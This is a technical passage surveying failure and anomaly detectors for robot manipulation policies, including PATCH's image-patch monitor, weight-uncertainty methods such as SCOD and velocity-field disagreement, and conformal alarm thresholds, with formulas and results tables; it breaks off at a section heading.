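An observation embedding compresses the whole camera image into one vector, so a mug at the edge of the table can change it as much as a mug in the robot's way. A monitor that keeps separate features for different parts of the image can ignore the mug at the edge. *PATCH* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a monitor, which uses the current action chunk to select which parts of the image to check.

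PATCH divides the view from a fixed overhead camera into patches, and an image encoder computes a feature vector for each. A small network, trained on normal rollouts, predicts what these vectors should be now, given recent images, the state of the arm and the action chunk. The network predicts a Gaussian for each of a patch's $C$ features, and the patch's anomaly score is the average negative log-likelihood of what the camera shows:

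$$e = \tfrac12\log 2\pi + \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left[\log\sigma_c + \frac{(z_c-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right]$$

where $z_c$ is the observed value of feature $c$, and $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are its predicted mean and standard deviation. This is a density in feature space, but for one small part of the image at a time.

PATCH then removes patches whose change could have come from the robot's own arm, gripper or held object. It calculates the gripper's upcoming path from the action chunk, projects this path into the camera image and widens it into a corridor. The monitor raises an alarm only if a change inside the corridor lasts for several frames. Where something unexpected has appeared, PATCH also replaces the observed features in its memory with the predicted ones. Otherwise, an obstacle that stayed long enough would become part of the network's baseline.

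Zhou and colleagues tested the monitor on 400 short recordings of two physical robot arms, one folding a towel and the other putting a cup on a rack. In a quarter of the recordings, an obstacle stayed in the robot's path, and the monitor was supposed to raise an alarm. The rest showed normal operation, a lasting change elsewhere on the table, or a hand or towel that entered the path briefly.

| Monitor | False alarms, normal operation | False alarms, change elsewhere | False alarms, brief obstruction | Lasting obstructions detected | Balanced accuracy |
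|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | 1% | 78% | 90% | 99% | 72% |
| Simplified FIPER | 3% | 26% | 39% | 86% | 82% |
| Patch changes alone | 9% | 12% | 97% | 98% | 80% |
| Patch changes in the corridor | 5% | 4% | 91% | 97% | 83% |
| Corridor and prediction | 5% | 5% | 31% | 94% | 90% |
| Full PATCH | 5% | 4% | 7% | 97% | 96% |

The cluster distance reacted to almost any visible change, as it had in the robot experiments above. Restricting attention to the corridor reduced false alarms from changes elsewhere. However, brief obstructions still set off the monitor until the researchers added the prediction network, the filter for the robot's own motion and the requirement that a change persist.

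The test suits PATCH unusually well because an event required an alarm if it was in the robot's path and lasted, the two properties PATCH is built to measure. The labels record obstructions instead of failed tasks, so a robot that dropped the cup without outside interference would not count as a case to detect. The simplified version of FIPER combined its two signals into one number, so its result is weak evidence about the original rule, which requires both.

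In live trials, a monitor had to stop the robot when something blocked its path and let it continue after a second robot or a person had cleared the obstruction. Over 20 trials each, PATCH signalled correctly in 18 and the simplified FIPER in 16, a difference that could easily be chance. PATCH then detected that the path was clear in 18 trials, but the simplified FIPER did so in only 7, and the robot finished the task in 17 and 6 trials respectively. PATCH locates the obstruction, so it could check whether that place had returned to normal.

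The policies in these experiments used Action Chunking with Transformers, an imitation-learning method that produces chunks without a denoising chain. PATCH needs only the finished chunk, so in principle it would work with a diffusion policy at any number of denoising steps. But a diffusion policy can plan to go left at one decision and right at the next, and the corridor would move with the plan. An obstacle on the left might be inside the corridor at one decision and outside it at the next, so the evidence might never last long enough to raise an alarm. PATCH also requires a fixed, calibrated camera, which rules out most mobile robots for now.

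## Uncertainty about the network's weights

Detectors based on weight uncertainty check whether other weights that fit the training data equally well would give a different output for the same observation. If they would, the data did not determine the output, which depends partly on accidents of training, such as the order of the examples. These detectors can therefore catch a mistake even when the policy's own samples agree on it, provided that another plausible network would act differently.

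### Estimating the alternatives from curvature

Agia and colleagues gave a curvature method as their example of a detector that is hard to apply to iterative denoising. *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) introduced a method of this kind called SCOD. SCOD needs a trained network, the network's training data and an explicit output distribution, such as class probabilities or a Gaussian whose mean the network predicts.

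Let $\theta$ be the parameters of that distribution for an input $x$, and $J$ the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights $w$. The Fisher matrix $F_\theta$ measures how much the distribution changes when $\theta$ changes. Combining the two gives a Fisher matrix for the weights:

$$F_w(x) = J^\top F_\theta\, J$$

For a small weight change $dw$, the KL divergence between the old and new output distributions is proportional to $dw^\top F_w(x)\,dw$. Averaging $F_w$ over the $M$ training inputs gives a matrix $\bar F$, which shows which weight changes would disturb the predictions on familiar data. The Laplace approximation treats the plausible weights as a Gaussian around the trained ones, narrow in the directions that the data constrain and wide in the others. The anomaly score is the expected change in the output under this Gaussian:

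$$S(x) = \mathrm{tr}\left(F_w(x)\,\Sigma\right), \qquad \Sigma = \tfrac12\left(M\bar F + \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2} I\right)^{-1}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the assumed spread of the weights before training.

For example, suppose a network's output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with unit variance, and all 1,000 training inputs are $(1, 0)$. These data determine $w_1$ but not $w_2$. With $\epsilon = 1$, the anomaly score is 0.0005 for the training input $(1, 0)$ and 1 for the input $(0, 1)$, because the output for $(0, 1)$ depends entirely on $w_2$.

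For a real network, $\Sigma$ would have one row and one column for every weight. SCOD keeps only the few directions that the training data constrain most and estimates them from random projections in a single pass over the data. Leaving out the others can only raise the anomaly score, so this approximation can cause false alarms but not missed anomalies.

Sharma and colleagues tested SCOD on a network with 11 million weights that estimates an aircraft's position and heading from a wing-mounted camera. The network was trained on clear morning images, and the unfamiliar images showed clouds or later times of day. SCOD, when applied only to the last layers, separated the two sets with an AUC of 1.000 and took 7.3 milliseconds per image, compared with 2.1 for the network alone. An ensemble of five networks reached the same AUC in 30.8 milliseconds. SCOD needs one backward pass for every number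 in the output, and this network outputs only two.

### The same weights used 100 times

A single denoiser call fits the scheme well because the training loss is a squared error, so a detector can treat the estimated noise as the mean of a Gaussian with fixed variance. On Push-T, each call needs 32 backward passes, one per output, or 3,200 for a chain of 100 steps. SmolVLA, a small generalist policy that generates 50 actions of seven numbers each in ten steps, would need 3,500. The average $\bar F$ has to cover noise levels and noise draws as well as demonstrations.

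The finished action chunk causes more trouble because its distribution has no simple formula. Its Fisher matrix requires the derivative of the log-density with respect to the weights, and the exact log-density contains the divergence integral. A detector could instead hold the starting noise fixed and differentiate the chunk itself. For a flow-matching policy with steps of length $\delta$, the sensitivity $G_n = dA_n/dw$ of the chunk after $n$ steps obeys

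$$G_{n+1} = \left(I + \delta\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial A}\right) G_n + \delta\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial w}$$

The last term is the direct effect of the weights on the current step, and the first carries forward their effect on all earlier steps. Backpropagation can compute both if the hardware stores or recomputes the activations of every call. But the result only describes how one sample moves, which can differ greatly from how the distribution changes. If the starting noise lies near the boundary between going left and going right, a tiny weight change can switch the chunk from one route to the other. The derivative is then very large even though both routes remain about equally likely.

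Comparing whole denoising paths avoids this problem. In the random sampler that Chi and colleagues use, every step that adds noise draws from a Gaussian. If all the steps do so, the divergence between the paths under two weight settings $w$ and $w'$ is a plain sum:

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(\text{paths}_w \,\|\, \text{paths}_{w'}\right) = \sum_k \frac{\gamma_k^2}{2\sigma_k^2}\; \mathbb{E}\left\lVert \varepsilon_w(O, A^k, k) - \varepsilon_{w'}(O, A^k, k)\right\rVert^2$$

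The finished chunk is part of the path, so the divergence between the two distributions of finished chunks cannot be larger than this sum. A curvature detector could therefore bound the divergence for the chunk by adding up its results for single calls, weighted by these factors. Neither Sharma and colleagues nor Agia and colleagues tried this. The bound suggests that the curvature method is still possible with repeated denoising, though slow.

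Memory is another constraint. With the settings used for the aircraft network, SCOD's random projections store 46 numbers per weight. For the 300 million weights that handle actions in the policy of Black and colleagues, that comes to 55 gigabytes in single precision. A developer would probably apply SCOD only to the last layers, which often improved detection in the original experiments.

### Why sampled actions are hard to compare

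An ensemble needs no derivatives with respect to the weights, but the developer has to train several networks. Training generalist policies from scratch several times would take too much compute, so Römer and colleagues fine-tune one pretrained policy several times, shuffling the data differently each time. For SmolVLA, 4,000 fine-tuning steps took about half an hour on one graphics card, so fine-tuning a second copy of a small policy is practical.

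The simplest way to measure disagreement is to sample a chunk from each policy and compute the distance between the chunks, but this distance can be larger for policies that agree than for policies that disagree. Suppose two policies both steer the robot past the block on the left, at −1, or on the right, at 1, with equal probability. Independent samples from the two policies land on opposite sides half the time, so the average distance is 1. If one policy instead always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 0.5, the average distance is only 0.5.

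Giving both policies the same starting noise removes this error, but the mean squared distance can still be the same for two policies with nearly identical distributions as for two whose distributions hardly overlap. If one policy goes left in 50% of cases and the other in 45%, about 5% of the starting noises lead to opposite sides, which gives a mean squared distance of about 0.2. The distance is also about 0.2 for two policies that each take a single route, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and means 0.45 apart. The KL divergence is 0.005 for the first pair and about 10 for the second.

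### Two methods from image generation

Berry, Brando and Meger developed DECU for image models in *Shedding Light on Large Generative Networks* (2024). As Römer and colleagues describe it, DECU trains an ensemble of latent diffusion models and compares their denoising means at one intermediate point. Their adaptation to flow matching follows each policy almost to the end of the path, at $\tau = 0.995$, and then evaluates all $M$ velocity fields on the same partly denoised chunk. With $D_{ij}$ for the squared distance between the velocities of policies $i$ and $j$, the anomaly score is

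$$S_{\mathrm{DECU}} = -\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\left(\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-D_{ij}}\right)$$

averaged over several starting noises. Using the same partly denoised chunk avoids the problem with sampled actions, but it means that the score depends on a single point near the end of the path.

With two policies, the score also has a maximum of $\log 2 = 0.69$, however far apart their velocities are, because learning which of two equally likely networks produced a chunk gives at most one bit of information. This limit makes it hard for a detector to tell moderate disagreement from severe disagreement. If each of SmolVLA's 350 outputs differs by 0.1, the score is already 0.66, and doubling every difference raises it only to 0.69.

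Jazbec and colleagues published a method in 2025 that avoids training an ensemble. According to Römer and colleagues, it applies a Laplace approximation to the last layer of a diffusion model and compares the resulting images in a semantic representation space, where distances reflect content rather than individual pixels. It models the outputs in that space as a single Gaussian, which Römer and colleagues warn may be unsuitable when there are several distinct possibilities. For a robot with two good routes, the Gaussian would be centred between them.

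Restricting the uncertainty to the last layer is also a strong assumption. If the layer computes $Wh$ from a feature vector $h$ and training minimises a squared error, the Laplace approximation gives each output a variance proportional to

$$h^\top\left(\sum_i h_i h_i^\top + cI\right)^{-1} h$$

where $h_i$ are the feature vectors from training and $c$ depends on the prior. This is close to a Mahalanobis distance without the mean subtracted, so the method mostly measures whether the features are unusual. If the earlier layers misread a scene and produce ordinary features, the variance stays low.

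Römer and colleagues fitted a last-layer Laplace approximation to SmolVLA, simplified by ignoring correlations between weights. Fitting took about five hours per trained policy, ten times as long as fine-tuning a second copy of the policy for 4,000 steps. The second copy also gave uncertainty estimates that agreed much better with the policy's success rates.

### Replacing likelihoods with velocity differences

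Römer and colleagues base their own detector, velocity-field disagreement, on the KL divergence between whole action distributions. If an ensemble of $M$ policies represents the plausible weights, the epistemic uncertainty is the average divergence of each policy's distribution $p_i$ from the mixture of all of them. The mixture is awkward to work with, but an inequality replaces it with comparisons between pairs:

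$$\frac1M\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\left(p_i \,\Big\|\, \frac1M\sum_j p_j\right) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{KL}\left(p_i\,\|\,p_j\right)$$

The left side is still at most $\log M$, while the right side can grow without limit. For two policies that each have a standard deviation of 0.1 and whose means are 0.5 apart, the left side is close to 0.69 and the right side is 6.25. When the means are 1 apart, the left side is almost unchanged and the right side is 25. The bound is therefore a poor estimate of the information, but it ranks strong disagreements better.

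Each pairwise divergence would normally require the likelihoods of both policies. Flow matching offers a shortcut because both policies start from the same noise distribution, so their divergence is zero at $\tau = 0$. Conservation of probability gives the rate at which it grows along the denoising path:

$$\frac{d}{d\tau}\mathrm{KL}\left(p^1_\tau\|p^2_\tau\right) = \mathbb{E}_{A\sim p^1_\tau}\left[(v^1 - v^2)\cdot\left(\nabla\log p^1_\tau - \nabla\log p^2_\tau\right)\right]$$

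For an exact flow-matching model, the velocity determines the gradient of the log-density:

$$\nabla\log p_\tau(A) = \frac{\tau\,v(A,\tau) - A}{1-\tau}$$

Subtracting this expression for one policy from the expression for the other cancels $A$ and leaves only the velocity difference. Integrating over the path gives the identity

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(p^1\|p^2\right) = \int_0^1 \frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\;\mathbb{E}_{A\sim p^1_\tau}\left\lVert v^1(A,\tau,O) - v^2(A,\tau,O)\right\rVert^2 d\tau$$

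which contains neither a density nor a divergence of the velocity field.

Two one-dimensional Gaussians with unit variance and means that differ by $m$ provide a check. At time $\tau$, both have variance $\sigma_\tau^2 = (1-\tau)^2 + \tau^2$, and their velocities at the same point differ by $m(1-\tau)/\sigma_\tau^2$. The integral becomes

$$m^2\int_0^1 \frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{\sigma_\tau^4}\,d\tau = m^2\left[\frac{\tau^2}{2\sigma_\tau^2}\right]_0^1 = \frac{m^2}{2}$$

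which is the standard formula for the divergence between these Gaussians.

The detector draws a batch of starting noises, and each policy in turn denoises them into finished chunks. At every denoising step, the other policy also evaluates its velocity on the same partly denoised chunk. The detector squares the difference between the two velocities, multiplies the square by $\tau/(1-\tau)$ and adds up the results to get the anomaly score. If both policies have learned the same two routes equally well, their velocities match everywhere and the score is zero, however varied the finished actions are.

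The factor $\tau/(1-\tau)$ becomes infinite at the end of the path, but the last evaluation comes one step earlier, so the sum stays finite. With ten steps, the sum for the unit Gaussians is $0.498m^2$, which is almost exact. The sum is less accurate for narrow distributions. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the true divergence is $50m^2$, but ten steps give $39m^2$ and four steps give only $11m^2$. A developer who shortens the denoising chain would therefore have to set a new threshold. In the narrow case, the last evaluation contributes 71% of the ten-step sum. This is consistent with an experiment by Römer and colleagues, in which dropping late evaluations reduced accuracy more than dropping early ones.

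The identity holds for exact velocity fields, so with trained networks the computed value only approximates the divergence.

### Predicting success and detecting failure

Römer and colleagues first tested whether high uncertainty at the start of a rollout correlates with a low success rate. They used ten long tabletop tasks from LIBERO and three generalist policies: SmolVLA, X-VLA and FastWAM, a larger model built on a video generator. The table shows the rank correlation between uncertainty and failure rate across tasks, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. For the Gaussian approximation, they adapted Jazbec and colleagues' method by replacing the Laplace approximation with an ensemble.

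| Anomaly score | SmolVLA | X-VLA | FastWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity-field disagreement | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Gaussian approximation | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Distance between sampled chunks | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.12 |
| Action-chunk entropy | 0.31 | 0.14 | −0.29 |
| DECU, adapted to flow matching | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Velocity-field disagreement performed best for every policy. DECU's low values could be due to its ceiling or its single evaluation point, and they are not evidence of how well the original method works on images.

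Epistemic uncertainty should also show where more data would help. Römer and colleagues used velocity-field disagreement to choose new demonstrations for three tasks on a physical robot arm. After 150 demonstrations, the average success rate was 47%, compared with 39% when they chose demonstrations at random. Each evaluation used only 30 rollouts, so the size of this gain is uncertain.

The researchers compared velocity-field disagreement as a failure detector against two detectors that use observations, logpZO and random network distillation, and two that use sampled actions. The Push-T policies were trained on only 50 demonstrations and tested in familiar scenes. LIBERO-Plus changes the camera, lighting, layout and other conditions of the LIBERO tasks. On the physical arm, the researchers added unfamiliar objects in the background. The table gives balanced accuracy.

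| Anomaly score | Push-T | LIBERO-Plus | Physical robot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity-field disagreement | 64% | 79% | 73% | 72% |
| logpZO | 53% | 68% | 70% | 64% |
| Random network distillation | 50% | 67% | 69% | 62% |
| Action-chunk entropy | 55% | 75% | 54% | 61% |
| STAC | 55% | 70% | 43% | 56% |

The gain over the observation detectors comes from fewer false alarms. Velocity-field disagreement had an average true negative rate of 81%, compared with 58% for logpZO and 54% for random network distillation. Its true positive rate was lower on both LIBERO-Plus and the physical robot. On the robot, it caught 60% of failures and logpZO caught 90%, so an operator mainly worried about missed failures could reasonably prefer logpZO. But many of the unfamiliar scenes were harmless, and a detector that compares policies can avoid raising an alarm over a new object that doesn't change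 either policy's actions.

Velocity-field disagreement also raised alarms later. On the physical robot, its average alarm in a detected failure came after 51% of the longest rollout's duration, compared with 14% for logpZO. Römer and colleagues also report a version of balanced accuracy that gives less credit to late alarms. On this measure, velocity-field disagreement averaged 60%, only about one percentage point above logpZO, and on the physical robot it scored 58% to logpZO's 64%.

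### What the second policy adds to the delay

While the robot is running, the detector can reduce computation by following only the path that the acting policy already computes and evaluating the second policy's velocities at a few points on it. The table shows the effect of these savings on the physical robot rollouts. Generating a chunk without the detector took 170 milliseconds.

| Source of alternative weights | Points on the path | Chunks | Balanced accuracy | Added time |
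|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four policies | 4 | 8 | 78% | 251 ms |
| Two policies | 4 | 8 | 73% | 89 ms |
| Two policies | 1 | 8 | 72% | 49 ms |
| Two policies | 1 | 1 | 70% | 32 ms |
| One policy and a copy with random noise in its weights | 1 | 1 | 68% | 29 ms |

The denoising chain accounts for little of the delay in the faster versions. The second policy has to process the observation with its own backbone, which takes about 25 milliseconds, while evaluating its velocity on eight chunks takes about 14. For a larger policy, the second backbone is likely to add the most time and memory.

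The method in the last row of the table needs no second round of training. Römer and colleagues added Gaussian noise to each of the acting policy's weight matrices, in proportion to the spread of the matrix's values. This noise ignores which directions the training data constrain. In the example with two weights, equal noise in both would make $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ look equally uncertain. The method therefore measures how sensitive the output is to the weights, which may only partly reflect missing data.

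It still came within two points of a second trained policy under the same conditions. But too much noise in the backbone reduced balanced accuracy to below 46%. Römer and colleagues compared many settings, apparently on the test rollouts, so 68% is probably optimistic. Adding noise only to the part that generates actions would avoid running the backbone twice, but then balanced accuracy never rose above 62%.

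### What two fine-tuned copies can miss

Two policies can agree by chance. If an unfamiliar scene has two equally plausible actions and each policy confidently and independently settles on one, two policies agree half the time, whereas four all agree only one time in eight. This may be why ensembles of four policies detected failures more accurately than ensembles of two. Ensemble size made little difference to how well uncertainty correlated with task success, but that test averages the uncertainty over many starting scenes, so a few chance agreements matter less.

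Two fine-tuned copies of one pretrained policy are likely to share any error that comes from pretraining. If the backbone misreads an instruction, as in the stove-burner failure that accel missed, both copies could make the same mistake and agree on every action. Shuffling the fine-tuning data does not correct mistakes in the demonstrations, since both copies still learn them.

Some changes in wording do make the copies disagree. When Römer and colleagues reworded the LIBERO instructions in increasingly unusual ways, disagreement rose as success fell, and it tracked success more consistently than the other measures they tried. Fine-tuning evidently makes the copies different enough that their outputs diverge on unfamiliar instructions. The amount of divergence probably depends on how long they train separately, since two copies that have barely moved from the same starting weights will agree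 on almost all inputs.

Not every failure comes from missing data. Velocity-field disagreement detected only 38% of failures on Push-T, where the scenes were familiar, and 30% on one of the three physical tasks, putting a toy brick in a drawer and closing it. A policy that has learned a task can still fail because a grasp slips or a movement is slightly inaccurate, and another policy that has learned the same task would not necessarily disagree with it beforehand.

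The KL divergence also measures disagreement relative to the precision of the actions. If two policies have a standard deviation of 0.01 and their means differ by 0.05, the divergence is 12.5. If the standard deviation and the difference between the means are both 0.3, it is only 0.5. A difference too small to affect the task can therefore raise an alarm when both policies are very precise.

### Estimating coverage from a single policy

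Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, published in October 2026, replace the second policy with a calculation on the features of the first. They store feature vectors from the training demonstrations and compute the variance of a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. With $z$ for the new feature vector and $Z$ for the stored ones, the anomaly score is

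$$S(z) = k(z,z) - k(z,Z)\left(K_{ZZ} + \lambda I\right)^{-1}k(Z,z)$$

where $k$ is a Gaussian kernel that measures similarity, $K_{ZZ}$ contains the similarities among the stored vectors, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. With one stored vector and $\lambda = 0.001$, the score is 0.001 at that vector, 0.75 where the similarity has fallen to one half, and close to 1 far away.

The formula contains no actions, so the method needs no labels or further training. It is a feature-space distance with a Bayesian interpretation. The variance describes functions that are plausible under the Gaussian process, but the policy could not necessarily learn them with other weights. While an ensemble relies on its members differing where data are missing, the kernel method relies on the features separating unfamiliar scenes from familiar ones, and it fails if the policy maps both to the same point in feature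 space.

Keller and colleagues tested two versions on SmolVLA. One uses the backbone's features before denoising starts. The other uses the action generator's features at the ninth of ten denoising steps, with denoising always starting from the same noise. They also reran the earlier comparison on the ten LIBERO tasks with newly trained policies.

| Anomaly score | Policies needed | Correlation with failure rate | Time to score 500 starting scenes |
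|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel variance, backbone | 1 | 0.77 | 0.8 min |
| Kernel variance, action generator | 1 | 0.75 | 8.9 min |
| Velocity-field disagreement | 2 | 0.75 | 38.8 min |
| Gaussian approximation | 2 | 0.66 | 13.8 min |
| Number of demonstrations per task | none | 0.82 | – |

The last row weakens the earlier evidence for velocity-field disagreement. The number of training demonstrations for each task predicted success at least as well as any uncertainty estimate. Initially, the policy had been trained on only three of the ten tasks, and it almost always failed the other seven. A high correlation therefore mostly shows that a method can identify which tasks were in the training data. That is useful when the tasks are unlabelled, but a monitor also has to distinguish good starts from bad ones within the same task.

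All the methods did much worse at predicting failure within a task from the first observation. After ten rounds of additional training, the AUC was 0.61 for the kernel method on the action generator, 0.57 for the kernel method on the backbone and 0.55 for velocity-field disagreement. Chance explains part of this, since 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated attempts at the same starting scene. This problem applies less to the failure-detection results of Römer and colleagues, because their detector kept observing the scene during the rollout.

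The methods differed more clearly when Keller and colleagues deliberately changed the starting scenes. Across 17 changes to the instructions, images, objects or robot state, the mean AUC for telling a changed scene from an unchanged one was 0.86 for the action generator, 0.81 for the backbone and 0.80 for velocity-field disagreement. More harmful changes were generally easier to detect, but not always. For example, mild image noise raised the anomaly score of the wrist camera's features without reducing success.

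Separate kernel detectors for each input can also show which input is unfamiliar. When the robot's reported gripper position was wrong by three centimetres, a detector that read only the robot state reached an AUC of 1.00, while the backbone version did no better than chance and the other two methods reached only 0.62. But the separate detectors found nothing unusual when the instruction belonged to another training task whose objects were missing from the scene, because every input was familiar on its own. In that case, the action generator's features gave an AUC of 1.00 and velocity-field disagreement gave 0.97.

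The kernel method saves the most time during preparation. Training a second SmolVLA took about four hours, and each round of additional training took another 35 minutes. Updating the kernel method's backbone version and scoring the candidate scenes took about one minute per round. The 50-fold advantage in the table overstates the difference for a runtime monitor, because Keller and colleagues timed the full version of velocity-field disagreement, not the reduced version, which adds 32 to 89 milliseconds.

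To monitor a whole rollout, the kernel method has to store features from throughout the demonstrations, not just the first frames. Keller and colleagues kept every tenth frame, about 10,000 vectors, which a graphics card can still process without approximation. They tested only one policy architecture in simulation. They did not measure how often the method raises a false alarm over a complete rollout, or whether its warnings come before a failure.

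## Setting an alarm threshold over a whole rollout

An alarm threshold that suits single inputs is usually too low for a whole rollout. A Push-T rollout contains up to 38 decisions, and a single false alarm can end it. If each decision in a successful rollout had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be $1-0.95^{38}$, or 86%. In practice, false alarms are correlated, because a camera image that looks odd at one decision usually still looks odd at the next. If they were perfectly correlated, the chance would stay at 5%. A developer rarely knows where a detector falls between 5% and 86%.

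Römer and colleagues tried a threshold of this kind in their work on FIPER. At each decision, they compared the current anomaly score with a high quantile of the scores from successful rollouts at the same point. The threshold flagged most of the successful rollouts as failures.

Dividing the 5% among the 38 decisions would be safe however they are correlated, but it leaves only 0.13% for each, and guaranteeing a rate that low takes at least 759 successful rollouts. Reducing each rollout to a single number and setting the threshold on that number takes far fewer.

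### A constant threshold on the running sum

For Agia and colleagues, that number is the sum of the anomaly scores over the rollout. The developer first runs the trained policy in familiar conditions and keeps $M$ successful rollouts, called the calibration set. Next, the developer computes each rollout's final sum and sorts the sums. The threshold is the $k$-th smallest, with

$$k = \lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

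where $\delta$ is the tolerated rate of false alarms and the brackets mean rounding up. In use, the detector raises an alarm as soon as the running sum exceeds the threshold.

The guarantee comes from conformal prediction, which assumes that the $M$ calibration rollouts and the new successful one are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to occur in any order. The new rollout's sum is then equally likely to take any rank among the $M+1$ sums, so the chance that it exceeds the $k$-th smallest calibration sum is at most $(M+1-k)/(M+1)$. The choice of $k$ keeps this bound at or below $\delta$. Agia and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the rollouts are independent draws from one distribution. Decisions within a rollout may be correlated in any way, because the guarantee only requires exchangeability between whole rollouts.

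The proof also requires that the running sum never fall, so that a rollout that crosses the threshold at any point also ends above it. True statistical distances meet this requirement because they are never negative, but the kernel density estimates of the KL divergence that STAC can use are sometimes negative. For example, if both old plans are at 0, the new ones are at −0.5 and 0.5, and the kernel bandwidth is 1, the estimated forward divergence is −0.13. Calibrating on the highest value of the running sum in each rollout would restore the guarantee.

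### How many successful rollouts it takes

At a 5% false alarm rate, 18 rollouts give $k = 19$, but there is no 19th sum, so the threshold is infinite and the detector never raises an alarm. With 19 rollouts the threshold is the largest sum, and with 50 it is the 49th smallest. The table also includes the lowest false alarm rate achievable with ten rollouts and a finite threshold. The table assumes that no two sums are equal.

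| Successful rollouts | Threshold | Expected false alarm rate | Chance that the actual rate exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | largest sum | 9.1% | 35% |
| 19 | largest sum | 5.0% | 14% |
| 50 | 49th smallest sum | 3.9% | 3% |

The last column matters because the guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets a developer might have collected. With any one set, the actual rate can be worse than the guaranteed average, and with a small set it often is.

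Agia and colleagues had only ten calibration rollouts for Push Chair. That is enough to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, but at 5% the formula in their appendix gives no finite threshold. Their detector did raise alarms on Push Chair, so they presumably used the ordinary 95% quantile that their main text describes, which can guarantee a rate of 9.1% at best. The test had too few successful rollouts to establish the actual rate, since one false alarm in ten is compatible with any rate from under 1% to over 40%.

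Even on the simulated tasks, with 50 rollouts each, the false alarm rate sometimes exceeded the limit. On boxes of familiar size, STAC raised false alarms in 5%, 6% or 10% of successful rollouts, depending on the distance measure. Agia and colleagues expected such deviations because they repeated the experiment with only a few random seeds. In Cover Object, output variance raised false alarms in 23% of successful rollouts with the object in its usual region. An unlucky choice of 50 rollouts would rarely produce a rate that high. The manual filtering may have contributed, because the researchers removed jittery successes from the calibration set and the guarantee therefore did not cover any that remained in the test.

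### A threshold that changes during the rollout

Anomaly scores can vary predictably over a task, for example rising whenever the robot makes contact. Xu and colleagues therefore let the threshold in FAIL-Detect follow the usual course of the score. They divide the successful rollouts into two groups. The first group provides the mean anomaly score $\mu_t$ at each time $t$ and a scale $s_t$, which is either constant or larger at times when successful rollouts vary more. For each rollout $j$ in the second group, they find its largest scaled deviation above the mean:

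$$D_j = \max_t \frac{S_t^{(j)} - \mu_t}{s_t}$$

where $S_t^{(j)}$ is the anomaly score at time $t$. (The printed formula subtracts in the opposite direction, which would measure how far a rollout falls below the mean.) The width $h$ is the 95% quantile of these deviations, and the threshold at time $t$ is $\mu_t + h s_t$. A rollout crosses this threshold at some point exactly when its largest deviation exceeds $h$, so the ranking argument applies again to one number per rollout.

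To see how the two thresholds differ, suppose a successful rollout takes 30 decisions, with an anomaly score of 3 at each of the first ten and 1 at each of the rest, for a total of 50. The threshold on the running sum is 54, and the time-varying threshold is 1 above the usual score at each decision. Now suppose another rollout goes wrong at decision 16.

| Anomaly score from decision 16 | Alarm from running sum | Alarm from time-varying threshold |
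|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | decision 23 | decision 16 |
| 1.5 | decision 28 | never |
| 1, as usual | decision 35 | never |

The time-varying threshold detects a clear rise immediately, even though 2.5 would have been normal earlier in the rollout. The running sum also detects a slight but lasting rise, though late. In the last row, the running sum raises an alarm only because the rollout has gone on too long.

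The cumulative sum test, an old method from industrial quality control, has some of both advantages. It subtracts the expected value and a small allowance from each score, adds the result to a running total, and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. Ordinary scores therefore don't build up, however long the rollout lasts. A developer could set the threshold by applying the same ranking argument to the highest total from each successful rollout. Römer and colleagues' sum over a window of recent decisions has a similar effect because it drops old scores.

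A weakness of time-varying thresholds is that they depend on elapsed time. If a robot makes contact two seconds later than usual, the detector compares its high score with a low threshold. If such delays also occur in the calibration rollouts, the width grows to accommodate them, making the detector less sensitive throughout the rollout.

It also needs more data, since only the second group sets the width. In simulation, Xu and colleagues used between 70 and 693 rollouts for this group. On hardware they used 12 to 23, and five of the eight thresholds relied on fewer than the 19 that a 5% guarantee requires. With 12 rollouts, the lowest rate that can be guaranteed is 7.7%. They also found that varying the tolerated rate between 1% and 10% had little effect on hardware. With 23 rollouts, the threshold changes only once between 4.2% and 10%, because the finite-sample rule selects the largest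 deviation for rates up to 8.3% and the second largest above that.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar, successful rollouts, but not missed failures. A detector with random anomaly scores also satisfies it, and catches about 5% of failures. Agia and colleagues write that a low false alarm rate makes any warning likely to indicate a failure, but this also depends on how often the policy fails. In Cover Object with the object in its usual region, the policy succeeded in 98% of rollouts. Even if a detector caught every failure there and raised false alarms in 5% of successes, only 29% of its alarms would be correct.

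Combining detectors changes the limit on the false-alarm rate. Sentinel raises an alarm if either STAC or the vision-language model does, so if each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the combined rate could reach 10%. Agia and colleagues claim no guarantee for the combination. FIPER raises an alarm only if both of its signals do, so its false-alarm rate can't be higher than that of either signal alone.

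A similar guarantee about missed failures would require calibrating on failed rollouts. By the same arithmetic, limiting misses to 5% takes at least 19 failed rollouts, and future failures would have to be exchangeable with them. That assumption is hard to defend when the monitor is meant to catch unforeseen failures.

Simulation makes failures safer to collect. In *TAIL-Safe* (2026), Ahmed and Begum collect them in a photorealistic copy of the robot's workspace and train a network to rate the safety of each state and action. When the rating falls below zero, their monitor adjusts the action to raise it again. They claim that the policy is guaranteed to succeed from the region above zero. Unlike a conformal guarantee, this one depends on the learned ratings being right.

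### Which rollouts to calibrate on

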